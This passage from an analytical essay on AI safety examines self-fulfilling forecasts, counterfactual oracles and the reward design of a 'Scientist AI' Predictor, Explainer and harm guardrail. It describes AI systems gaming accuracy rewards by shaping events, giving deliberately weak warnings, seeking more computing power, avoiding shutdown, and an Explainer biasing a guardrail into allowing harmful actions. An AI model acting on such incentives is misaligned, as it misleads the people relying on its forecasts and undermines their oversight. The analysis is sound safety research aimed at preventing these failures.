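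A stable forecast can still have a large effect on events. Suppose depositors trust a forecaster so much that the chance of a bank run equals whatever probability it publishes. Every forecast then matches the true probability, but a forecast of 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25, while forecasts of 0% and 100% have none. An accuracy reward therefore gives the forecaster a reason to make the outcome certain by publishing 0% or 100%, but no reason to prefer one to the other.

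Checking such forecasts against events may not reveal the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true ones. Stable predictors can also have high error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases where methods for finding them arrive at the one with the highest error, which in the bank example is the 50% forecast.

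Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that when several predictions would each be correct once published, a system should choose among them without considering their consequences, for example by picking the one that expresses the least certainty about the future. For the bank, that would presumably be 50%. This forecast has the worst score of all the correct ones, so a system trained on its accuracy after publication would learn to avoid it.

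An accuracy reward can also distort warnings. Suppose a bridge has a 90% chance of failing if nobody repairs it, and engineers will repair it, lowering the chance to 1%, if the published risk is above 20%. Forecasts of 90% and 21% would both lead to the repair, but the first would have an expected squared error of about 0.80 and the second about 0.05. The forecaster would therefore do best by giving the weakest warning that still leads to the repair, even though the engineers need to know that the risk without repairs is 90%.

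### Answering as if nobody will read the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to get the 90% answer. An oracle here is an AI that can do nothing except answer questions. In their *counterfactual oracle*, there is a small probability of an "erasure", an event that hides the answer from everybody. After an erasure, an automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer. Let F be the quantity to predict, o the oracle's answer and S a proper score. The reward is

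R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. Only hidden answers can earn a reward, and a hidden answer can't affect F. The oracle therefore does best by giving the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer. For the bridge, it would report 90%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the predictions, the profits range from 0 to 25. If the public sees a prediction, the company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, a company that would otherwise earn 6 earns 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The correct public prediction for this company is 10.5, because that prediction would raise its profit to 10.5. The network learned only from hidden predictions. Its error on those fell to zero, but its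 public predictions remained too low.

The method depends on what happens after an erasure. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, they must still test the treatment when the answer is hidden, or there will be no result to score. If they instead ask a second oracle the same question, the first oracle is rewarded for predicting what will happen after they read the second one's answer, which defeats the purpose of hiding the first answer. The automatic scoring system must also resist manipulation. Erasures would also withhold urgent warnings, such as one telling engineers that a bridge is dangerous.

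*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids real erasures by having them occur only in the world model that the system uses for planning, so the answers depend on that model being accurate. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, points out that the approach doesn't require a reward or utility function, because a program that only predicts the next item in a sequence can use it too.

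Fornasiere and colleagues draw on this work, but they would ask how probable an event would be if the system gave a particular answer, rather than what would happen if nobody read the answer. They would repeat this for several answers. In the election example, the system would report that publishing 50% leads to a 60% chance of winning and publishing 70% leads to a 65% chance. People could then decide what to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues consider it an open problem how to ensure that a system answers such questions accurately.

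### Believing against the evidence

Philosophers have found a similar problem in theories of rational belief. Some theories hold that a person should have the beliefs that are expected to be most accurate. In *Epistemic Decision Theory*, Hilary Greaves (2013) tests this idea on cases where having a belief affects the facts.

In the Promotion case, Alice's boss is more likely to promote her if she is less confident that he will. If her confidence is x, the chance of promotion is 1 − x. The expected squared error is lowest at x = 0.5, which is also the only belief that matches the resulting chance. The most accurate belief is therefore also the one the evidence supports, even though Alice's belief influences the outcome.

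In the Imps case, Emily can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − x/2, where x is her confidence that there is a child in front of her. If she believes what she sees (x = 1), each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, and her total expected squared error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she convinces herself that there is no child in front of her (x = 0), all ten are certain to come out. She is then completely wrong about one child and right about ten, so her total error is 1. Emily therefore maximises her expected accuracy by denying what she can see.

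The logarithmic score gives complete denial an infinite penalty, but it doesn't solve the problem. Under that score, Emily would do best by being about 6% confident that there is a child in front of her, with an expected loss of 6 bits instead of 10.

Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein (2019), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, reply that Greaves's cases mix evaluating a belief state with evaluating the act of bringing it about. They argue that an act is good if it makes the world better, whereas a belief state is good if it fits the world as it is, and that the evaluation of states determines what it is rational to believe. Emily should therefore not count the summerhouse children's reaction as a merit of her belief.

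This is a good answer about belief, but it doesn't cover the choice of computations, because running a computation is an act. Suppose the summerhouse children respond to how Emily spends her time instead of to her beliefs. If she does a long sum in her head, all ten will come out. Otherwise, each will toss a coin to decide. Doing the sum lowers her total expected error from 2.5 to 0, although the sum has nothing to do with the children. Her beliefs fit the evidence throughout, so Konek and Levinstein's reply gives no reason to object to them. Similarly, a program that predicts its own data centre's power use could make its prediction accurate by running a job that keeps every processor busy.

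### When an epistemic reward gives no reason to change the world

Suppose a system runs a computation c and then honestly reports its beliefs about a target Z, under the logarithmic score. If the computation doesn't affect Z, the average score is

−H[Z] + EIG(c)

The first term reflects how uncertain Z was beforehand, and the second reflects how much the computation reveals about it. A system has a reason to change the world if it can improve its reward by altering Z, by switching to a different target, or by affecting the targets of later questions. Four conditions together prevent this:

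- *Fixed target*: someone other than the system chooses the question and its weight before the computing starts.
- *Closed computations*: the system can choose only from a set list of computations, and these have no side effects that bear on its reward.
- *Separate scoring*: the reward for each question depends only on that question, so the system gains nothing from making later questions easier or more informative.
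- *No feedback from deployment*: the scores come from outcomes that the system's answers could not have affected, such as old records.

Under these conditions, H[Z] is the same whatever the system does, so its choice of computation can affect the reward only through the EIG. Two computations that have the same EIG about the target earn the same reward, even if they would leave the rest of the world in different states. The same reasoning applies to other proper scores, with the Bayes risk in place of entropy.

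Each of the earlier cases breaks at least one condition. The table gives the most important failure in each.

| Case | Condition that fails | How the system can raise its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy-seeking agent with a television | Fixed target | Watch whatever is hardest to predict |
| Information-seeking agent with a locked box | Closed computations | Break the lock to learn more |
| Prediction-seeker with a delusion box | Closed computations | Replace its inputs with predictable ones |
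| Road forecaster that advises the council | Separate scoring | Influence how uncertain later mornings are |
| Election, bank and bridge forecasts | No feedback from deployment | Publish forecasts that make events predictable |
| Emily and the mind-reading children | No feedback from deployment | Hold a false belief that makes other facts certain |
| Emily's long sum | Closed computations | Run a computation for its side effect |

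An oracle that meets only some of the conditions can still be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. They stress that it must maximize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous in combination.

The conditions concern what the reward favours, but a trained network may still behave differently. If developers train only on old records, a network that ignores the effects of its answers gets the same score as one that would exploit those effects after deployment. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that an oracle that does not consider the effects of its predictions would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody yet knows how to make training more likely to produce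 one.

### Whether the conditions make a decision-quality reward harmless

Much of the argument also applies to decision-quality rewards. If a fixed table gives the utility of each action in each state, the expected utility after a computation is

V(b) + VOC(c)

where V(b) is the value of the best action on the current beliefs. Under the four conditions, with the table and its decision as the fixed target, the system can't change V(b), so it can gain only by running computations that improve the decision. Even a table that ranks some states far above others would give it no reason to bring those states about.

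Besides meeting the four conditions, the decision-maker must choose the best action under the same utilities that determine the reward, as it does in the formula. In the earlier example, the prosecutor wanted convictions, while the judge wanted correct verdicts. If a developer trained a network on old case files and rewarded it whenever a simulated judge convicted, all four conditions would be met, but training would still favour investigations that lead to convictions. A proper score rules this out because the reward is highest on average when the report matches the evidence. A decision-quality reward rules it out only if the further requirement is met. If that requirement and the four conditions are all met, neither kind of reward gives the system a reason to change the world.

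### The demand for more computing power

Over a long horizon, both kinds of reward can give a system an incentive to acquire more computing power. Before subtracting the time and resources that computation uses, the VOC and the EIG are never negative for a reasoner that updates correctly, so a larger budget can't lower its expected reward. Suppose a new processor would improve the average reward per question by 0.02 units, which could be bits or decision utility, and getting it would take time that the system could otherwise use to earn 10 units. Getting the processor increases the expected total reward only if the system expects to answer more than 500 questions with it. Over a million questions, the processor would add 20,000 units.

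The same calculation gives the system a reason to avoid being switched off, since it would then lose the reward from every later question. Bengio and colleagues warn more generally that even innocuous goals can lead an AI agent to seek power and preserve itself. Here the system has a preference about who controls the processors, even though they are only a means to better answers.

The demand for computing is sometimes limited. A yes/no question with a fixed answer contains at most 1 bit of uncertainty, and once the system has resolved it, further computing earns no more reward. Under a decision-quality reward, this can happen sooner, when no further result could change the decision. But a reward for information about everything in the environment creates a demand with no practical limit. High stakes can also increase the demand under a decision-quality reward, because each improvement in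 the decision then justifies more computing.

Charging the system for computation reduces how much it uses, but gives it a reason to lower the charge. If it uses 100 units of computation per question, halving the charge per unit saves it as much on each question as getting 50 of those units free. A fixed budget that the system cannot change avoids this problem. Scoring each question separately removes the benefit of acquiring processors for later questions, but if a single question takes weeks to answer, acquiring more processors could help before the answer is due. The list of available computations must therefore exclude any step that obtains more resources.

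## Which reward a non-agentic scientist AI needs

Scientist AI has limited computing for questions it can't answer exactly, so it needs a way to choose which lines of reasoning to follow and for how long. Several rewards could guide that choice without giving the system a reason to change the world. They differ in how much computing they waste and in who decides which errors matter most.

### How the system chooses what to compute

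The 2025 version of the Scientist AI proposal uses "computational uncertainty" to mean doubt that more computing would remove, as opposed to doubt from too little data. An example is being unsure whether 8,051 is prime before testing it.

To reduce computational uncertainty, the system would spend extra time generating explanations, arguments and proofs. Developers would train it to favour short explanations that reduce the uncertainty in its answer to the question asked. This resembles a reward for information gain about that answer, with the preference for short explanations acting as a penalty on computation.

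The 2025 proposal also has a network that suggests physical experiments. It suggests an experiment more often when the result is expected to give more information about which scientific theory is right. To learn how informative experiments are, the system samples a candidate experiment, then a relevant theory from its current beliefs, and then a result that this theory predicts. The system would screen out dangerous experiments before people carried any out. But experiments act on the world, and the proposal warns that the system might tamper with its sources of information. The passive system that Fornasiere and colleagues describe would not seek experiments.

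The 2026 design separates the Predictor, which estimates probabilities, from the Explainer, which proposes what to think about. Bengio and colleagues let the Predictor answer a question directly or with the Explainer's help. With help, the process works as follows:

1. The Explainer proposes a small set of statements that may bear on the question.
2. The Predictor samples whether each statement is true, using its own probabilities.
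3. The Predictor estimates the answer, taking those truth values as given.
4. The system repeats this, often with other sets of statements, and averages the results.

For a mathematical conjecture, the statements might sketch a proof, which could justify more confidence than the Predictor's immediate guess. During training, the same process makes the Predictor estimate things that nobody observed directly. If a document claims that a software patch is safe, the Explainer must include "the patch is safe" among its proposed statements, so the Predictor has to judge whether the patch is safe as well as whether somebody said so.

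Bengio and colleagues say that the Explainer learns to propose relevant statements, but they don't define relevance or give a training objective for it. For software that calls tools, they define success as improving the training objective. The same rule would reward the Explainer for accuracy, so a good explanation would be one that brings the Predictor's answer closer to the exact posterior.

The 2025 wording could also mean a reward for lowering the entropy of the answer, which would be a poor choice for questions about harm. Suppose the estimated chance of harm starts at 0.8%. An explanation that lowers it to 0.4% removes 0.030 bits of entropy, while one that raises it to 2% adds 0.074 bits. Below 50%, lower entropy always means a lower probability, so this reward would favour explanations that make actions look safe, even though safety isn't part of its definition. An accuracy reward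 doesn't have this bias. If 2% is the exact posterior, the explanation that raises the estimate to 2% earns about 0.009 bits on average.

### A guardrail with limited computing

One proposed use of the Predictor is as a guardrail that blocks actions likely to cause harm. Suppose allowing a harmful action incurs a loss of 100 and blocking any action incurs a loss of 1. If the chance of harm is p, allowing the action has an expected loss of 100p, so the guardrail should block it when p is above 1%.

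The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues define withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with withholding it. For example, if the chance of harm is 0.1% without the answer and the limit is a tenfold rise in the odds, the guardrail withholds the answer once the chance of harm with it reaches about 1%. In that case, the guardrail is equivalent to the simple threshold.

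Now suppose that two actions are waiting for approval and there is time for only one computation.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm now | 50% | 0.8% |
| Chance of harm after computing | 10% or 90%, equally likely | 0 (probability 0.84) or 5% (probability 0.16) |
| Information gain | 0.531 bits | 0.021 bits |
| Expected cost now | 1 | 0.8 |
| Expected cost after computing | 1 | 0.16 |
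| Value of computation | 0 | 0.64 |

The guardrail blocks the action in Query 1 whatever the computation shows, because even a 10% probability of harm is far above the threshold. In Query 2, it currently allows the action. After the computation, it would still allow the action if harm turned out to be impossible, but would block it if the probability of harm turned out to be 5%. Its expected loss would then be only 0.16, from a 16% chance of blocking the action at a loss of 1.

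Under a pure information reward, the AI would choose Query 1, which yields about 25 times as much information but doesn't change the guardrail's decision. With 100 queries of each kind and time for 100 computations, it would use all of them on the first kind. The guardrail would then allow 100 actions that each have a 0.8% chance of causing harm. If the risks are independent, there is a 55% chance that at least one is harmful. Under a decision-quality reward, the AI would use the computations on the second kind. On average the guardrail would then block 16 more actions, and none of those it allowed would cause harm. The expected total cost would be 116 instead of 180.

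### A logarithmic score on the question asked

One design rewards each computation for improving the logarithmic score of the answer. If questions share limited computing time, this reward leads to the wrong choice in the guardrail example. Developers can avoid this by giving every question its own fixed budget. The guardrail would then run both computations, wasting the one on Query 1 but getting the full benefit of the one on Query 2.

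The logarithmic score can also lead to a bad choice within a single question. Suppose another computation for Query 2 has about a 1% chance of raising the estimate to 50%, and otherwise lowers it to 0.3%. Its information gain is higher than the original computation's (0.028 bits instead of 0.021), but it saves only 0.49 instead of 0.64. Choosing by the logarithmic score would therefore lose 0.15, which is much less than the loss from ignoring Query 2 altogether.

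If the fixed-target and other conditions from the previous section hold, this design adds no preference about what happens in the world. People still influence the system by choosing which questions it answers and how much computing each one gets. The design suits a service that answers questions for the public, where nobody knows which decisions the answers will affect. It also meets Bengio and colleagues' requirement that, in the Predictor's training, the exact posterior must be the only set of answers with the best possible score.

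### A score weighted towards the thresholds that matter

A proper score can also reflect the guardrail's losses, because every such score for a yes/no question is equivalent to a weighted set of threshold decisions. The simplest version puts all the weight on the 1% threshold. The penalty is 99 for a report below 1% when harm occurs, and 1 for a report above 1% when it doesn't. This score gives the same values of computation as the example, 0 for Query 1 and 0.64 for Query 2.

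A designer unsure of the right threshold can spread the same total weight evenly between 0.5% and 2%. Computing on Query 2 then earns 0.57, and computing on Query 1 still earns nothing. But neither version distinguishes a report of 10% from one of 90%, so the exact posterior is not the only best answer. Adding the ordinary squared error gives the Predictor a reason to report every probability accurately. Query 1 then earns 0.16 and Query 2 still earns 0.57, so the reward correctly favors Query 2.

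This design uses stakes weighting but doesn't give the system a preference for a world with less harm. The developers set the weights before training, so if they later decide the threshold should be 0.1%, they have to retrain the system.

The weights on thresholds can conflict with the formal version of consequence invariance, which requires training to treat interchangeable futures alike. A possible remedy is to use the same score for every question, with equal weight on thresholds near 1% and 99%, so that a statement and its negation are treated the same way. The weights on different questions would also have to treat interchangeable futures alike.

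The remedy wastes some computing. For example, an action might have a 99.2% chance of causing harm, and a computation would move that probability to either 100% or 95%. If all the weight is on the 1% and 99% thresholds, this computation earns the same 0.64 as the one on Query 2, even though the guardrail will block the action either way.

Extra weight at both ends fits epistemic caution, one of the aims that Bengio and colleagues set for the Predictor. At a tolerance of 2%, for example, the Predictor fails if it reports less than 1% when the exact posterior is above 2%, or more than 99% when the exact posterior is below 98%. If the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions it gets in practice, such failures become rare as training continues, though some unusual questions may still get overconfident answers.

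### Decision utility in an outer program

The costs of 100 and 1 can also stay outside the trained networks. Bengio and colleagues already surround the Predictor with an ordinary program, the Scaffold, which calls the Predictor and decides what to release. Every choice the Scaffold makes must follow explicit, audited criteria, which may use the Predictor's estimates of harm. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, leave it to people to define unacceptable harms, risk thresholds and the decisions that need human approval. The Scaffold could also use the guardrail's costs to decide which questions get more computing.

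To do this, it needs a forecast of what a computation would find. The Predictor can provide one, because the data and the prior determine the exact posterior even when nobody has calculated it. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a statement such as "the exact probability of harm is below 1%" is either true or false, and the Predictor can estimate its probability. In Query 2, that estimate would be 84%. Queries about other thresholds could show that the remaining 16% is on a harm probability of 5%.

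Let p′ be the chance of harm after the computation. If the guardrail currently allows the action, the computation is worth

E[ max(0, 100p′ − 1) ]

If it currently blocks the action, the computation is worth

E[ max(0, 1 − 100p′) ]

For Query 2, the first formula gives 0.16 × (5 − 1) = 0.64. For Query 1, the second gives 0, because both possible results are above 1%. An auditor can check every number in these calculations. If the people in charge decide to set the penalty for harm at 1,000, they change one number in the program. The threshold falls to 0.1%, so the guardrail blocks the action in Query 2 unless a computation brings the estimated probability of harm below that. That computation is now worth 0.84.

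The program can also track risk across many decisions. Bengio and colleagues warn that individually acceptable releases could add up to an unacceptable risk, as in the example of 100 actions with a 0.8% risk each. One option they mention is a risk budget that the system updates as it goes.

These formulas are myopic, and they assume that the computation will reveal the exact posterior. For a shorter computation, the program would need a forecast of the Predictor's next estimate, which also takes computation and may be wrong. If the Predictor mistakenly assigns probability 1 to the exact figure being 0.8%, the program will calculate that checking has no value. Using a small part of the budget on randomly chosen questions would help reveal such mistakes.

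This design includes an explicit preference against harm, but the guardrail already includes that preference, and the Predictor isn't trained on it. If people define harm badly, the program will waste computation and the guardrail will block the wrong actions, but they can correct the definition without retraining the Predictor. This matters because Bengio and colleagues think harm is very difficult to define. They think a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own.

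The program should use the same loss function as the guardrail's decision. If a company secretly programmed it to reward approvals for their own sake, it might skip every computation that could lead to a block, much as the prosecutor chose investigations that led to convictions. An auditor could find that instruction in an outer program by reading the code.

### Decision utility inside the trained network

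Developers could instead train a network to choose the computations that most reduce the guardrail's costs. This design could be the most efficient to run. The network could plan several steps ahead in a fraction of a second, without a separate forecast for every computation, if it worked as well as the one in Huang and colleagues' treatment experiment.

If developers score the network on old records and meet the other conditions from the previous section, the reward gives it no reason to change the world. But developers can't read the costs of 100 and 1 from its weights, or easily check whether it learned those costs or something else that gave similar results in training. The details of the reward also matter a lot. If developers reward a fall in the network's own estimate of the guardrail's expected cost, a groundless revision of Query 2 from 0.8% to 0.1% would earn 0.7, more than the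 0.64 available from the real computation.

This design also weakens the safety argument that Bengio and colleagues make for the Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if it would substantially raise the odds of a specified harm despite the guardrail. Their bound is

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training loss before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The argument for expecting a small C is that nothing in the training signal depends on the consequences of deploying the Predictor's answers. That argument would no longer apply if a reward based on real harms shaped those answers. Such a reward might make dangerous Predictors rarer if it were well designed, but a faulty one could make them more common.

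The table compares the four designs. The rewards for the logarithmic score are in bits, and the others are in the guardrail's cost units.

| Design | Reward for Query 1 | Reward for Query 2 | Preferences it brings in | Who sets them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 0.531 | 0.021 | None about outcomes | Nobody, though people choose the questions and budgets |
| Weighted score with squared error | 0.16 | 0.57 | Some errors count more than others | Developers, before training |
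| Outer program | 0 | 0.64 | The guardrail's existing preference against harm | Whoever is responsible for the guardrail, at any time |
| Trained network | 0 if training succeeds | 0.64 if training succeeds | Possibly others that nobody intended | Developers choose the reward but can't fully check what the network learns |

Combining the logarithmic score with the outer program is probably best. Developers would train the Predictor and the Explainer for accuracy on the question asked, and the outer program would decide which questions get more computing. It could also choose between the computations available for one question, which would recover the 0.15 that the logarithmic score loses on Query 2. The weighted score is a reasonable alternative where an outer program can't forecast the results of computations well enough. The trained network is faster, but that seems a poor reason to build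 into its weights costs that people may need to inspect or change.

### Whether the Explainer must be neutral

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the Predictor (their "estimator") must be strictly neutral. The Explainer (their "generator") may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, as long as the Predictor evaluates them neutrally. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can benefit from a powerful prover without trusting it.

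The 2026 design supports this claim in one important way, because the Explainer can only raise a question and the Predictor supplies the probabilities of the answers. Suppose a software patch has a 40% chance of containing a flaw, and installing it has a 5% chance of causing harm if the flaw exists and none otherwise. The overall chance of harm is 2%, so the guardrail should block the patch. If the Explainer decided how often to assume that the flaw exists, and assumed it only one time in ten, the estimated chance of harm would be 0.5% and the guardrail would allow the patch. Because the Predictor supplies the 40%, the estimate is still 2%.

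More generally, the exact posterior gives the same average whichever statement S the Explainer proposes:

P(harm) = P(S) P(harm | S) + P(not S) P(harm | not S)

If the Predictor matched the posterior exactly, a biased Explainer could waste computation but could not change the answer. But the Predictor's direct answer would then already be right, so the system wouldn't need the Explainer. Averaging over explanations improves an answer only when the Predictor's probabilities aren't perfectly consistent with each other, and then the Explainer's choice of statements can affect the result.

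For example, suppose the Predictor's direct estimate for another patch is 0.8%. The Explainer can propose either of two statements:

| Statement | Chance that it is true | Chance of harm if true | Chance of harm if false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patch changes how the server handles logins | 50% | 3.6% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Engineers tested the patch on a similar server | 50% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

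The averages differ because the Predictor's probabilities are inconsistent. If the Explainer proposes each statement half the time, the final estimate is 1.2% and the guardrail blocks the patch. If it proposes the statement about testing nine times in ten, the estimate is 0.56% and the guardrail allows the patch. The Predictor evaluates each statement the same way in both cases, so its neutrality does not guarantee a neutral result.

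The Explainer could make this choice without a hidden goal. A reward for lowering the entropy of the answer would favour the statement about testing, because 0.4% is closer to certainty than 2%.

The comparison with proof systems is strongest when the Explainer offers something the Predictor can check completely, such as a mathematical proof or a working example of a security flaw. A bad prover can fail to produce a proof, but it can't easily get a sound verifier to accept a false one. An average lacks this protection, because the Explainer can change it by leaving out a consideration. The effect of an unhelpful Explainer also depends on the guardrail's default. It mostly causes unnecessary blocks if the guardrail blocks actions until somebody shows they are safe, but it can let harm through if the guardrail allows actions until somebody finds a danger. In the earlier example, the guardrail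 would keep allowing the action in Query 2 if the Explainer never proposed the statement that might raise its risk to 5%.

A biased Explainer could also make coordinated errors more likely. Bengio and colleagues use the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate why dangerous Predictors should be rare. To cause severe harm, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 important messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. An Explainer that habitually avoided a certain kind of risk could cause many of these errors at once, so they would be far from independent.

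The average can still be accurate when the Explainer proposes strange, speculative or misleading statements, as long as the rule for choosing among them doesn't favour a particular answer. The claim that only the Predictor must be neutral is too strong without that condition.

### Correcting for the choice of explanations

The right correction depends on what the Explainer chooses. If it samples complete hypotheses, the system can use importance weighting, which weights each hypothesis by its correct probability divided by the probability that the Explainer proposes it. In the example of the flawed patch, the flaw has a probability of 40% but the Explainer proposes it only 10% of the time, so those samples get a weight of 4. Samples without the flaw get a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. The average is then 0.1 × 4 × 5% = 2%, the correct value. Importance weighting gives noisy results when the Explainer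 rarely proposes an important hypothesis, and it can't help if the Explainer never does.

The 2026 design has no equivalent set of correct weights, because the exact posterior would give the same answer through any statement. If different statements lead to different answers, that is a sign that the Predictor has made an error. Bengio and colleagues intend to penalise such inconsistencies during training, which should reduce the Explainer's influence over time. But this penalty applies to the statements that the Explainer proposes, so it may not correct a tendency to omit certain statements.

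Until the inconsistencies are small, the guardrail can allow for them with a safety margin. Bengio and colleagues recommend margins based on the Predictor's likely error, and the disagreement between explanations gives a rough measure of that error. In the example of the two statements, the biased average was 0.56%, but the statement about logins led to an estimate of 2%. With a margin of 1.44 percentage points to cover the difference, the guardrail would block the patch.

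The margin works only if the system detects the disagreement. If the Explainer proposes the statement about logins one time in ten, there is a 12% chance that it won't appear in 20 proposals. Some proposals should therefore come from another source, such as a fixed list of statements that the system must consider for every question of a certain kind. For a software patch, the list could include two possibilities that Lu and Bengio mention, that the patch interrupts an essential service and that it introduces a new security weakness. A second Explainer could also look for considerations that the first one missed.

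Deciding when to stop can also bias the estimate. Suppose each explanation leads to an estimate of either 0.4% or 2%, with equal probability. The average over a fixed 100 explanations would fall below the 1% threshold only about 0.6% of the time. If the system could instead stop as soon as the running average fell below 1%, it would do so more than 60% of the time, usually after the first explanation.

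An outer program that allocates computing by its value could cause the same problem, because it also uses the current estimate to decide whether to continue. One solution is to use a first set of explanations to decide how much computing to use on a question, and then report the average of a new set whose size is fixed in advance. This uses more computing but removes the bias from stopping early.

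Developers could test the Explainer on old questions with known answers. For each question, the system would produce one estimate from statements the Explainer chose and another from statements drawn at random from a broad list of relevant ones. The Explainer's estimates should be more accurate. If they are consistently too low on questions about harm, while the random ones are not, the Explainer's choices are biased. Neither of the 2026 papers reports such a test, so the size of any such bias in a working system is unknown.
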